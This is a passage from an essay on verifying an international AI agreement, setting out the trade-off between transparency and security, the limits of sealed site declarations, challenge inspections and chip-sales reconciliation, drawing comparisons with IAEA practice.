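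These two groups disagree mainly about how much secrecy states would lose by verifying an agreement, and less about whether they could verify one. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. They are probably right, but this approach gives up confidentiality, because an inspector with enough access to a data centre to verify almost anything can also learn almost anything about it.

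Information that reassures a rival can also help it attack. Perry calls this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff", a term borrowed from the political scientist Jane Vaynman. The cryptographers hope to reduce the risk by releasing only the reassuring information. They can largely do this for lists and totals, but for training runs they still depend on hardware that nobody has shown to be secure against a major state. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on people to keep the data confidential.

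### What none of the designs can fix

A sealed list proves only what a state declared, so it can't reveal sites the state left out. Opening random entries helps little. If North Korea hid one data centre in a square it had declared empty, opening 30 of its roughly 151,000 empty squares would have about a 0.02% chance of including the right one, and someone would still have to inspect that square to find the data centre.

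Philippe and colleagues propose challenges instead. If the United States suspected a particular square, it would name the square and North Korea would have to prove whether the list included a site there. If the list did include one, inspectors could visit later as planned; if not, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection.

A challenge reveals information to both sides. North Korea would learn where American intelligence had been looking, as Iran does when the IAEA asks about a site. The Americans would confirm the location of every declared site they guessed correctly, and with unlimited challenges they could work out the whole list, so the number of challenges would need a cap. The draft AI treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, for different reasons, and a similar limit could work here.

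AI has an advantage over uranium because so few companies make advanced chips that the body could compare the committed total with their sales records. A shortfall would show that chips were missing, but not where they were. The comparison would not detect smuggled chips or chips a country made itself in secret.

An opened entry is of little use until someone checks it on site, and an inspector who counts the chips in a building also sees the cooling, the power supply, the guards and perhaps the names on the doors. The draft treaty would allow fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres. This would protect the sites where secrecy matters most, but other governments may well think cheating is most likely there.

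Secrecy becomes a problem when other governments have to act on a finding. Suppose a sealed program reports that a data centre has 400,000 unexplained chip-hours, enough for a banned training run. The monitoring body knows something is wrong but cannot show why. The operator will blame a faulty sensor. Other governments will want to see the logs before they impose sanctions, and the operator can refuse, citing the promise to keep them secret. Amano was in much the same position over the sampling at Parchin.

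The draft treaty permits states to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort. A state that does so must publish a statement identifying "the specific AI-enabling activities and assets targeted," so those details would no longer be confidential.
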